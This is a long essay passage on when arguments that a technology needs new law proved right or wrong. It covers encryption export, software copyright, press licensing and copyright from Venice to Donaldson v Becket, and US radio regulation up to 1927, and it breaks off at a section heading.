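# When Novelty Arguments About Technology Were Right and When They Were Wrong

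## What a novelty argument claims and how to judge it

A novelty argument is an argument that a technology is new in a way that existing legal or moral categories cannot handle, and therefore needs its own rules. The opposing argument, a continuity argument, is that an existing category already covers it. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers have had this dispute over printing, broadcast radio, encryption software and the early internet, and are now having it over advanced AI.

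In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains printed encryption programs. The Department said he did not. A week later he asked about a disk holding the same programs. The Department classed the disk as a "defense article", on the list that also covers tanks and body armor, so he needed a license to send it abroad. Karn sued. He made the continuity argument, that the disk should have the same freedom as the book, while the government made the novelty argument, that code a machine can read is a piece of cryptographic equipment. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the distinction stand. The judge relied on Karn's concession that encrypting with the printed code takes more time and effort than using the disk.

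### Four separate claims

Someone who says that a technology is new and that the law has no place for it is usually making four claims at once. The first is that the technology does something nothing before it did. The second is that it fits an old legal category badly. The third is that a particular rule must change. The fourth, which is much broader, is that a whole body of law or a whole authority does not apply to the technology at all. Each claim needs its own support, but people who have shown that a machine does something new often write as if they had also shown that the old law does not apply.

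The dispute over software copyright contained all four. David Friedman's essay *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001) recounts how judges had to decide whether a program stored in a computer chip was a "writing" that copyright could protect. The program did something new for a text, since it ran a machine and nobody was meant to read it. The category also fitted badly. The novelist John Hersey, who sat on the national commission on the subject, compared such programs to machine parts, calling them "elaborate cams". In 1979 a federal court in Illinois concluded that copyright did not cover a program in this form, but a court in California held the opposite in 1981. Congress had amended the copyright code in 1980 to include software expressly. It changed one definition and kept the rest of copyright law, without having to deny that programs were unlike books.

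Courts that refused to protect computer programs could cite a 1908 precedent that player-piano rolls were not writings either. Software was put outside copyright by a continuity argument, which treated it like an older technology. Whether a technology is old or new therefore does not settle how much law will apply to it.

A novelty argument can serve either side. Governments have used it to gain control, as with Karn's disk. In 1961 a divided Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require a license before anyone showed a film, a kind of advance censorship that American courts rarely tolerate for newspapers. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* describes the ruling as applying "at least in the case of motion pictures". Others have used the argument to escape control. Thomas Donaldson, who had a growing brain tumor, asked a California court to let him have his body frozen before he was legally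 dead, hoping that future doctors could revive and cure him. Existing law treated freezing a living person as murder, and he lost in 1992.

The most influential novelty argument for a new right is probably *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They wrote that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private life, and that libel law could not help because it protects reputation, while these injuries were to feelings. Property law did not fit either. If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the law will stop a stranger from publishing the fact, even though it has no literary value and the man does not want to sell it. They also discussed an English case about etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, in which the court had forbidden both copies and a printed description. Warren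 and Brandeis concluded that judges had long been protecting something wider than property, which they called "an inviolate personality". Judges could therefore apply an existing principle to the new threat and recognize the right without waiting for a legislature.

### How a technology can unsettle a rule

Friedman distinguishes three ways in which technological change affects law, and they lend support of very different strength to a call for new rules.

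A technology may make a rule easier or harder to break or enforce. Cassette recorders, floppy disks and computer networks made protected works cheap to copy, and networks also made it harder to find out who had copied them. Search engines made enforcement easier, because a copyright owner could look for a stolen passage in a billion places within seconds. Such changes don't affect the rule's purpose, so the natural response is to adjust penalties or methods of enforcement, though Friedman thinks that in some cases, such as home taping, the old law became unenforceable.

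A technology may also change the facts that justify having a rule or doing without one. Before 1891 British authors had no copyright in the United States, yet some earned more there than at home because type was set by hand. An American publisher who had paid the author for advance proofs could sell the book while his rivals were still setting their pages. If a pirate edition appeared, he could issue a cheap "fighting edition" to keep the pirate from recovering his costs. Once printers could copy pages photographically, pirates no longer had to set type, and the publisher lost the lead that had let authors manage without legal protection.

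Finally, a technology may undermine the concepts in which a rule is written, such as "writings" or "mother". For nearly all of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was certainly its mother. When a woman carries an embryo made from another woman's egg, either woman could be called the mother. In 1993 the California Supreme Court chose between them by asking who had intended to raise the child. Friedman gives death as another example. He imagines a man frozen after legal death, whose wife remarries and whose heir inherits. Ten years later, when revival has begun to look possible, the wife's new husband and the heir steal the body and burn it. They are guilty of burglary and vandalism, but they cannot be guilty of murder because the man was already legally dead. Friedman expected artificial intelligence to be harder still, because the law assumes that each person has one definite identity,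 while anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of a program.

Friedman points out that whether technology requires new law depends on how general a rule one is willing to accept. If courts resolved every question about parentage by doing whatever best serves the child, no reproductive technology would ever require a new rule, but nobody could predict the outcome. Friedman therefore asks whether new rules are needed at the level of generality of those that courts now use to decide cases, and he finds that they sometimes are. This standard is a useful check on defenders of continuity, who can always win by retreating to a broader principle, and on advocates of novelty, who can always win by describing the old rule more narrowly than anyone applies it.

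In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard object to a different habit, asking whether a technology is "exceptional". Technological exceptionalism is the view that some technologies differ enough to require systematic change in law, and Crootof and Ard think it leads lawyers to treat recurring problems as if they were new. They sort the problems by the kind of legal doubt involved. It may be unclear whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims where it does apply, or which institution has the authority and competence to decide. They argue that any technology can raise all three doubts. According to the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026), their coursebook *Technology Law* applies the same method to railroads, smartphones and imaginary teleporters. Their warning seems right, but it does not settle whether a particular novelty argument was sound,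 since a familiar kind of doubt can still have an unfamiliar answer.

### What US courts ask about a law on speech

Many of the disputes over printing, radio, code and the internet were about speech, and a few legal concepts recur in them. Licensing before publication means that nobody may publish without official permission. Until 1695, England required licenses for printers and presses, and state or church officials had to approve each text. Liability after the fact leaves everyone free to publish and imposes punishment or damages only once somebody has done harm. The threat of a penalty may also silence a writer, but the writer makes that choice, and a court considers the harm before it punishes anyone.

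American lawyers call control in advance "prior restraint", and courts presume heavily against it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, struck down a state law under which a judge could permanently forbid a newspaper to print further scandal. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "subsequent punishment" was the appropriate remedy for abuses. The presumption has exceptions. Film censorship survived, although later rulings put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt decision by a judge. In the 1971 case over secret Vietnam War documents, the Court refused a ban, but at least five justices accepted that some publications might justify one. Justia also describes a 1979 injunction against an article on nuclear weapons, which ended when the same information appeared elsewhere and the ban was of little use.

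Before asking whether a speech law is valid, a court must decide whether the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech, applies at all. Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, distinguishes coverage, meaning which activities the Amendment governs, from protection, meaning when a regulation of those activities violates it. Plenty of talk is not covered. Schauer, in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment*, lists antitrust, securities regulation, criminal conspiracy and most of evidence law among the fields in which governments control words without any First Amendment dispute. An advocate who argues that computer code is not speech is therefore making a much larger claim than one who argues that code is speech and that the government has good reason to restrict it.

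If the Amendment does apply, much depends on which test the court uses. The Congressional Research Service describes three in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies when the reason for a law has nothing to do with content, the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

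The choice among them can decide the case. Colorado forbade licensed counselors to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. A federal appeals court regarded the counseling as conduct, applied rational-basis review and upheld the ban. In March 2026 the Supreme Court considered the same counseling and held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech when applied to a counselor who only talks to her clients. It sent the case back for strict scrutiny. According to *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* (Howe, 2026), the Court also strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

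Courts sometimes treat novelty as a reason to decide as little as possible. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that required the video platform to leave either Chinese control or the American market. The Supreme Court recalled a 1944 warning that judges facing the "totally new problems" of the airplane and radio should take care not to "embarrass the future". The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny and stressed that their ruling was narrow.

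### Two verdicts

A novelty argument held up in law if lawmakers or judges adopted the special rule its advocates wanted and the rule lasted. It held up on the facts if the reason they gave for the rule was true and stayed true. The two verdicts are often the same, but they can differ in several ways.

Judges may decline to examine the facts behind a novelty argument. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same programs from the internet and other sources, so controlling the export of his disk protected nothing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to consider this because it would not second-guess the President's foreign-policy judgment. The government's victory is thus poor evidence that the export rule kept encryption out of anyone's hands. Conversely, a correct claim of novelty may not change the law. Programs really were unlike writings, but copyright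 law treats them as literary works.

Facts can also change after a ruling. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law against sending indecent material to minors online, relying partly on a finding that most noncommercial speakers could not afford to check ages. In 2004 it found a second such law probably unconstitutional, since filtering software seemed less burdensome and perhaps more effective than the age checks then available. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornographic websites to verify age, and called the methods "established". Better technology can explain only part of this change, because the Court also used a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the earlier laws had effectively banned speech between adults, while the Texas law merely burdened it.

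### Six questions to put to each claim

The following questions make it possible to compare claims about very different machines. None of them is decisive alone.

1. Did the old rule rest on a fact that the technology changed? An advocate should be able to name the fact, as one can with the head start that hand-set type gave to a book's first publisher. "Everything is different now" names nothing.

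2. Did the change last? A limit on what machines can do may disappear within a few years, and a rule written around it can then outlive its reason. The age-check rulings show how much can turn on the technology of a particular decade.

3. Had the old rule been tried, and had it failed? Congress outlawed tools for breaking digital locks in 1998, when easy copying had already made copyright hard to enforce. That is a stronger basis for a new rule than a forecast that the old one will fail.

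4. Was anyone within reach to hold responsible? Liability after the fact assumes a defendant whom a court can find, such as the owner of a newspaper. Friedman asks how one could sue a person on an encrypted network without knowing his name or "what continent he lives on".

5. Did the advocates ask for one rule or for a whole new order? Friedman would keep the ordinary rules of parentage for children conceived in the ordinary way and add one rule, based on intention, for the rest. A legal status between living and dead would be a much bigger request, because marriage, inheritance and the law of murder would all have to take account of it.

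6. Who stood to gain? Crootof and Ard observe that a permissive approach to a new technology and a precautionary one put the burden of seeking new rules on different people: those whom the technology harms, or those who profit from it. How large, concentrated and politically powerful each group is affects whether anyone corrects an early mistake. An interested advocate may still be right. The judge in Karn's case remarked that he wanted to export the disk "for profit", which has no bearing on whether a disk differs from a book.

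## Printing: control before publication and a right to copy, 1469 to 1774

Printing with movable metal type began in Mainz, Germany, around 1450 and soon led to two novelty arguments. Churchmen and kings argued that print spread ideas too far for anyone to call them back, so nobody should print without permission. Printers argued that print made copying so cheap that whoever paid to publish a book needed a legal monopoly on it. In England, one trade guild profited from both arguments.

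### What the press changed

Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated western European book production over thirteen centuries. Their figures, charted by Tentotwo (2011) in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, give about 2.7 million manuscript books for the fourteenth century and 5 million for the fifteenth. Printers started only halfway through the fifteenth century, but they produced about 12.6 million copies by 1500 and another 217 million over the next century.

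These totals are rough. Historians count the surviving editions and multiply by a guess at how many copies a printer usually made. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* describes a popular commentary that went through more than 100 editions. One scholar assumed 400 copies of each and arrived at over 40,000 books, but assuming 300 would be equally reasonable and would lower the total by some 10,000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* finds the manuscript estimates even less reliable, because they depend on many corrections to a small sample. Even if printers made only half as many books as Buringh and Van Zanden think, they still made more in fifty years than scribes made in a century.

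In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) estimates that book prices also fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a later article for the LSE, he and Skipper Seabold reported that prices kept falling for more than a century, by 2.4 percent a year, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for changes in the books themselves. At the lower rate, a book that cost 100 coins in 1450 would have cost 18 in 1550. It is less clear that the press broke with an older trend. Paper had probably made books cheaper before Gutenberg, and AI Impacts notes that the English price series contains only 32 price quotations from before 1450.

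The press also encouraged shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate buyers, according to a paper by the economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550*, 2025). These were the readers bishops and ministers most feared would be misled.

Some people disliked the press without wanting a law against it. In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* to persuade monks to go on copying by hand. He argued mainly on moral grounds that copying kept monks from idleness and that writing out scripture slowly helped them take it to heart, so the press would deprive them of a form of devotion. He told of a scribe whose writing fingers had not decayed years after his death. Trithemius also predicted that parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book perhaps two hundred.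 He was wrong about paper, since many libraries hold paper books from the 1490s in good condition. He had *In Praise of Scribes* itself printed in Mainz in 1494.

### Permission before printing

In May 1515, Pope Leo X argued for requiring permission before printing, in a decree approved by a council of the Catholic Church and reproduced in IntraText's *V Lateran Council*. Leo praised printing because it let people own many books "at small expense" and would help the Church to train scholars. But he had heard complaints that printers in many countries were selling books that contained errors of faith and attacks on prominent people, and he feared that worse would follow. He therefore banned printing any text in any diocese until the bishop or his delegate, together with the local inquisitor, had examined it and signed a warrant. The examiners had to act "freely and without delay" or face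 excommunication. A printer who disobeyed the order would have his books burned, pay a fine of a hundred ducats, stop work for a year and be excommunicated.

The Church had condemned books long before printing. Europeana's *Book Censorship and Banned Books* mentions a papal list of banned works from about 496, and World History Encyclopedia's *Index of Prohibited Books* says the medieval Church burned the writings of the reformers John Wycliffe and Jan Hus. A bishop who burned a heretic's manuscripts could hope to destroy a good part of them, because each had taken a scribe weeks or months to make. Once a printer had sold several hundred copies, the bishop had little hope of finding them all. Leo complained about old errors, but printing gave him a new reason to stop them before anyone copied them.

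In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first official Roman Index, which banned about 550 authors as well as individual works. Censors used it to decide what printers might publish. According to Fordham University's *Index librorum prohibitorum, 1557-1966*, many churchmen considered it too restrictive, and in 1564 Pius IV replaced it with a version that became the model for later ones. *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books* (Byrne, 2022) reports that people often ignored the first Index. The Index could still ruin booksellers. *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (Kostylo, 2008) quotes a bookseller from Brescia who complained in 1568 that books in use one year were, by the next, "good only to throw to the fish".

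### How English licensing worked

English governments at first encouraged printing. *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020) dates the first Act in its favor to 1484 and the first of many hostile proclamations to 1528. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, binders and booksellers. The charter allowed the guild to seize illicit editions, and members recorded in a register which of them had the right to print each book. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1566*, finds the first explicit link between the Company's property interests and the government's control of opinion in the 1566 decree of Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury.

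The court tightened the system with two further decrees. In 1586 it confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required approval from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. It also forbade books that broke the Company's ordinances, as Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008) explains, so a royal court now backed the guild's rules. In 1637 it banned printing any work not first entered in the Stationers' Register. Grolier Club's *A decree of Starre-Chamber concerning printing* calls this decree unpopular and says it lasted only four years, because Parliament abolished the court in 1641.

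After the monarchy returned, Parliament revived most of the 1637 rules in the Licensing Act of 1662 (full text in British History Online, *Charles II, 1662*). A bookseller had to take a handwritten copy of a book to the licenser for its subject. Senior judges approved law books, a secretary of state approved history and politics, and the Earl Marshal approved heraldry. Nearly everything else went to the Archbishop, the Bishop of London or a university chancellor. The licenser certified that the text contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the state or good morals, and a copy stayed in an official registry so that he could detect later changes. The bookseller also had to enter the title in the Stationers' Register, which secured his sole right to print it. The license appeared at the front of the book.

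Much of the Act dealt with equipment and labor. Parliament declared that it knew no surer remedy than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses". Besides the king's and the universities' printers, it allowed twenty master printers, most of them with no more than two presses. Each had to give security of £300. Nobody could let a room to a printer, build a press or cast type without first telling the Company. Since journeymen without work tended to print in secret, masters had to hire them. The Company's officers, with a constable, could search the premises of anyone in the trade on suspicion, so established booksellers could raid their competitors. An offender lost the right to practice his trade for three years, and permanently after a second offense.

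The Crown could also prosecute printers under ordinary law, without needing a licensing statute. In 1664 it hanged the printer John Twyn for treason over a book that defended rebellion.

In 1664 Richard Atkyns, a royalist who claimed a royal patent to print law books and was fighting the Stationers over it, published *The Original and Growth of Printing*. He argued that printing belonged to the king because Henry VI had bought it. In his account, Henry's agents went to Haarlem in the Netherlands, bribed a workman named Frederick Corsells and brought him under guard to Oxford, where he set up a press before William Caxton set up his in Westminster. Atkyns cited a manuscript that nobody else could find and an Oxford book dated 1468. The scholar Conyers Middleton refuted the story in 1735, and bibliographers now read the date as a misprint for 1478. If the story had been true, the king could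 have controlled printing as his own property, without asking whether it was dangerous or relying on a statute that Parliament had passed for only two years.

### Milton, Locke and the end of licensing

The end of Star Chamber had left the Stationers without protection. In April 1643 they petitioned Parliament, arguing for both press regulation and property in their copies, as Deazley's *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008) describes. Parliament brought licensing back by an order in June. The poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a license.

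Milton argued that Greek and Roman magistrates had acted only against blasphemous and libelous writings, and only after they were written, while Catholic inquisitors had invented the practice of approving books in advance. He believed that nobody can choose truth or virtue without having met its opposite. He also thought the licensing order could not work. Licensing books would not protect morals, he argued, unless the government also licensed songs, dances and conversation, and a royalist newspaper was reaching London every week despite the order. He expected that anyone learned enough to judge books would hate to spend his days reading bad ones, so the work would fall to ignorant men, and serious authors would have to submit to them like schoolboys.

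Milton defended liability after publication. He wanted printers to put a name to each book, and for those that proved mischievous he recommended "the fire and the executioner". He did not extend his tolerance to open Catholicism. Parliament kept the licensing order, and in 1651 and 1652 Milton himself acted as licenser of the government's newspaper.

The Act of 1662 was temporary, so its supporters had to win a vote whenever it ran out. British History Online's *Charles II, 1665* records one of the renewals. The Act lapsed in 1679, returned in 1685 and expired for good in 1695. Shortly before the final expiry, the philosopher John Locke sent comments on each clause to Edward Clarke, a friend in the House of Commons. Locke thought vague words such as "offensive" let licensers stop whatever displeased the party in power. He argued that people should be free to print whatever they might say,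 and should answer for both in the same way. He compared gagging people for fear of heresy to chaining their hands for fear of violence.

Most of his comments were about trade. The Company's monopoly on classical authors forced scholars to pay high prices for bad editions and kept better Dutch ones out. English books were so expensive and poorly made that foreigners hardly bought them. He could not understand how the gentry had come to let messengers search their houses. He suggested that if each book carried the name of its printer or bookseller, the courts would have someone to hold responsible.

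The Commons refused to renew the Act and sent the House of Lords a list of reasons. Members complained that licensers could charge whatever fee they liked and that imported books grew moldy at the customs house. They asked how a customs officer could know that a package held books before he opened it, since the Act forbade him to open a package of books unless a censor's delegate was present. They also objected to a clause that exempted the stationer John Streater from the Act. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay observed in the 1850s that the list contained nothing on whether free printing was good, and that these petty complaints "did what Milton's Areopagitica had failed to do". He was right about the list, though Locke had also argued for free printing on principle.

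Several bills to restore licensing failed in the following years, and ministers turned to seditious libel, the crime of publishing matter that brought the government into contempt. In 1704 they prosecuted the journalist John Tutchin for accusing them of corruption and incompetence. Chief Justice Holt told the jury that no government could survive if people were free to spread a bad opinion of it. Tutchin escaped punishment only through a procedural error. Truth was no defense, and until 1792 judges usually allowed jurors to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to. The law applied to handwritten and printed attacks alike. William Blackstone, in his *Commentaries* of 1769, defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", which still allowed prosecutions like Tutchin's. Parliament abolished seditious libel in England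 and Wales in 2009.

### A right to copy

In 1469, at the request of the German printer Johannes of Speyer, the government of Venice gave him the sole right to print in its territory for five years. The councillors called printing "entirely unknown to the ancients", but Kostylo shows that Venice had already been giving such monopolies to immigrants with new skills for about a century. Johannes died within months, which ended the grant. Venice gave no printer a monopoly for the next seventeen years, and by 1480 at least fifty printers had worked there.

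Free competition made Venice the leading book producer in Europe but ruined many printers. By 1473 people were complaining that books flooded the city. Printing 930 copies of a Bible cost 450 to 500 ducats in paper and labor, at a time when a typesetter earned 50 or 60 ducats a year, and a rival could reprint a book without having paid for the manuscript or the editing. Paganino de Paganini, who put the cost of his own Bible at over 4,000 ducats, blamed "perfidious rivalry" for the ruin of his house. *Commentary on Marcantonio Sabellico's privilege (1486)* (Kostylo 2008) identifies the privilege that the historian Sabellico obtained that year as the first known to have been granted to an author. From the 1490s publishers regularly applied for the sole right to a particular title, and by 1526 the government had granted at least 254.

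Soon there were too many monopolies, and in 1517 the Venetian Senate revoked them all and promised new ones only for "new books and works" (Kostylo 2008, *Commentary on the Venetian Senate's first Decree on Press Affairs*). Kostylo attributes the idea of literary property more to the growth of a market in books than to the press alone.

In England the equivalent of a Venetian privilege was an entry in the Stationers' Register. Entries didn't expire, and members of the Stationers' Company bought, sold and inherited their "copies" like land. When the Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, the Register lost its legal force. The Stationers first asked Parliament to bring licensing back. When that failed, they argued instead on behalf of authors, who they said would have no reason to write if anyone could reprint their work.

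Parliament responded with the Statute of Anne, which took effect in April 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the right from him, fourteen years of exclusive printing. The author could have fourteen more if he was still alive when the first term ended. Books already in print received twenty-one years. Anyone could own a copyright, whether or not he belonged to the Company. Owners had to register their titles and give copies to libraries, and officials could lower the price of overpriced books. Locke had earlier proposed a limit of fifty or seventy years in his comments to Clarke.

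When the old copyrights ran out in 1731, the London booksellers asked Parliament for longer terms and did not get them. They then went to court with a continuity argument. They claimed that an author had always owned his work under the common law, the rules that English judges had built up from custom and earlier cases. On this view, the statute had only added penalties, for a limited time, to a permanent right.

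*Millar v Taylor* (1769) concerned James Thomson's popular poem *The Seasons*, whose statutory terms of protection had run out. Andrew Millar owned the copyright, and Robert Taylor had reprinted the poem. The court of King's Bench decided for Millar by three votes to one. Lord Mansfield considered it just that an author should profit from his own ingenuity and labor, and found that principle in the common law. Justice Yates dissented, reasoning that a man can own a manuscript but that nobody can exclusively possess the ideas in it once he has published them. An inventor had no perpetual right to stop others from copying a machine he had shown to the world, and Yates saw no reason to treat an author better.

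After Millar's death, Thomas Becket and several partners bought the rights to the poem and sued Alexander Donaldson, a Scottish publisher of cheap reprints. *Donaldson v Becket* reached the House of Lords in 1774. Most of the judges who advised the Lords thought that the common law had once given authors copyright in their work, but they split almost evenly on whether the statute had ended it. Lord Camden attacked the booksellers' evidence for an ancient right, which came from royal patents, Star Chamber decrees and the Company's bylaws. He called these "the effects of the grossest tyranny and usurpation". The Lords decided for Donaldson, so copyright in a published book lasted only as long as Parliament allowed.

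### How much print itself caused

Both novelty arguments assume that the press had effects of its own. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein defended that assumption most strongly in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors with each copy, while a printer could send the same text, table or map to readers in many cities and correct it in the next edition. She called this typographical fixity. It let the young astronomer Tycho Brahe compare the tables of Ptolemy and Copernicus at home, without years of travel and copying, and she thought modern science depended on such comparisons.

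Adrian Johns, in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), denied that the printing press by itself made texts fixed. Early readers had good reason to distrust print. Pirates issued altered texts, and printers corrected sheets while the press was running, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio differ from one another. Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star catalogue in 1712 against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies he could get. Johns argued that people trusted a book because guilds, licensers and learned societies had worked to make some books trustworthy. He and Elizabeth Eisenstein debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, where she replied that he had looked mainly at London and had neglected how much less reliable manuscripts were.

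The economic evidence partly supports both Eisenstein and Johns. Dittmar found that European cities that had set up a press in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than similar cities without one. Since richer cities might have attracted printers, he also checked the result using distance from Mainz, which influenced how early a city got a press but not how fast it had grown before. This supports Eisenstein's view that the press mattered. However, Dittmar and Seabold found that one more printing firm in a city lowered book prices by 25 percent, and that Protestant ideas spread further where several printers had been competing before Martin Luther's protest of 1517. The effects of the press therefore depended on the market, as Johns would expect. On this evidence, the English limit on the number of master printers probably restricted what people read more than licensers'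 reading of manuscripts did, and it also protected the income of the remaining printers.

### The verdict on each claim

The claim that print needed permission in advance shaped English law for over a century, with interruptions, and then gave way to rules that applied to any kind of writing. The Catholic Church kept its Index of forbidden books until 1966. Advocates of licensing were right that print carried ideas further and faster than scribes could, and that remained true, but they were wrong that rulers could govern safely only by approving books first. Licensing did not stop secret presses or imported books, and the English state survived without it, though with the help of severe libel prosecutions.

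Parliament accepted the claim that cheap copying needed a new exclusive right when it adopted a version of that right in 1710, and it has extended the term many times since. The claim was also right on the facts, because a pirate who has paid nothing for a manuscript can undersell the publisher who bought it. The evidence for a short right is better than for a long one. Venice became the capital of European printing while it granted almost no monopolies, and William St Clair's *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period* (2004) describes how cheap editions of older English authors multiplied after 1774.

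The booksellers' claim that they had owned this right all along failed in law, and Camden's criticism of the history behind the claim was largely fair. The booksellers' best documents came from the licensing system, which was itself a special rule for the press.

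## Broadcast radio: interference and scarcity, 1912 to 2026

England stopped licensing printers in 1695, and American judges later came to regard requiring a license to publish as nearly forbidden. Licensing returned with radio, and since 1927 the United States has required every broadcaster to hold a license, which officials may renew or refuse according to "the public interest".

Two novelty arguments supported this system. The assignment argument was that each frequency needs a single user in each area, and that government must choose the user. The scarcity rationale was that government may also supervise what broadcasters say, because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. Someone can accept the first argument and reject the second, but many economists have rejected both.

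### Why two stations cannot share a channel

A radio transmitter makes electric current swing back and forth in an antenna, which sends out a wave. The number of swings per second is the wave's frequency. Early broadcasters used frequencies of several hundred kilohertz (thousands of swings per second), though they often gave the wavelength in meters instead. To carry sound, a station made its wave stronger and weaker in step with the voice or music. This spread the signal over about five kilohertz on either side of the main frequency, so each station needed a channel about ten kilohertz wide.

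When two stations of similar strength use the same channel, an ordinary receiver cannot separate them. Drivers passing from one station's territory into another's hear what Community Networks' *Wireless Commons Part 1* describes as news and music competing through static. If the stations' main frequencies differ slightly, the listener also hears a whistle at the difference between them, so stations at 990 and 991 kilohertz produce a steady tone of 1,000 cycles per second. A wave too weak to carry an intelligible program can still cause a whistle when it meets a stronger one, so a station spoils reception over a much larger area than it serves. At night the upper atmosphere reflects these waves back to the ground hundreds of miles away, which spreads the interference further. Printed newspapers do not interfere with each other in this way.

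### Hoover's system and its collapse

Interference troubled ships and naval stations before anyone broadcast to the public. According to the R Street Institute (2018), the Navy warned the Senate Commerce Committee of "a state of chaos" on the air. After the *Titanic* sank, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required everyone who used a transmitter to get a license from the Department of Commerce. Each license stated the station's wavelengths and operating hours. Licenses were free and gave nobody an exclusive right to a frequency. Congress had in mind telegraph operators who sent messages to one another, and the available frequencies had room for them.

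Regular broadcasting began on November 2, 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh announced the results of the presidential election. Westinghouse owned the station and hoped to sell more receivers. The country had three broadcasting stations in September 1921 and 576 at the end of 1922, according to a count reprinted in the economist Thomas Hazlett's *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). Hazlett blames the government for the first crowding because the Department of Commerce had put all the stations on a single frequency, 833 kilohertz, and left them to divide the airtime among themselves.

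Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, reacted by refusing new licenses, and the Intercity Radio Company sued. In February 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that Hoover could not turn away applicants, because Congress had given him no standard for choosing among them, but could select wavelengths and hours to reduce interference. Hoover then opened about 70 channels. He gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA, made smaller stations share, and processed new applications slowly or not at all, despite the ruling.

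Anyone who wanted a station now had to buy one. The Department accepted this and licensed whoever bought the equipment. The *Chicago Tribune* paid $50,000 for a station in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a free license instead and learned in January 1926 that every frequency was taken. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that a station would cost the unions $250,000. Stations that shared a channel usually divided the hours themselves. Stephen Davis, the Department's chief lawyer, gave senators the example of WRC and WCAP in Washington, and WRC later bought WCAP's time.

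None of this had a firm basis in the statute. WJAZ, a Chicago station owned by the Zenith Radio Corporation, was licensed to broadcast for two hours on Thursday nights. It moved without permission to a wavelength that the United States had informally left to Canada, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the 1912 Act gave Hoover no power to impose such limits. Hoover did not appeal but asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and on July 8 William Donovan, the acting attorney general, agreed with the court. According to the Federal Judicial Center, broadcasters could now ignore the frequency, power and hours specified in their licenses.

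By December, about seventy-five new stations had gone on the air and about as many old ones had changed wavelengths, according to a magazine article that Hazlett quotes. The Supreme Court later put the number of new stations at almost 200 by late February 1927. Listeners complained of squeals and whistles. Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the confusion spread to force Congress to act. Hoover's memoirs make this plausible, since he recalled that when he had asked for a law earlier, committee members replied, "it is working well, so why bother?"

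WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, went to court instead of to Congress. It had broadcast at 990 kilohertz since December 1925 to an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's brief of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In September 1926 another Chicago station, WGES, moved to a frequency 40 kilohertz away. WGN complained that stations within 100 miles of each other needed to be 50 kilohertz apart. WGES answered that 40 was enough and blamed any remaining noise on listeners' cheap receivers.

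In November Judge Francis Wilson of the Cook County Circuit Court ordered WGES to keep 50 kilohertz away. He called the situation "new and novel in a court of equity", but he found old rules that fitted it. Under one of them, in the western states, the first farmer to divert a stream and use the water may keep later arrivals from taking it. Wilson reasoned that a station that had spent money to build an audience on a frequency deserved similar protection. The magazine *Radio Broadcast* welcomed the decision as "a most acceptable precedent", but noted that it came from a court of limited jurisdiction.

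Congress moved quickly to prevent such rights. In December 1926 it passed a temporary resolution that limited broadcasting licenses to ninety days and required every applicant to sign away any claim to a wavelength. The Radio Act of February 23, 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could assign frequencies, power and hours and grant licenses for up to three years. The Act required the commission to judge applications by "public interest, convenience, or necessity" and forbade it to censor programs. In 1934 Congress transferred these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still has them.

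### Would property rights have been enough?

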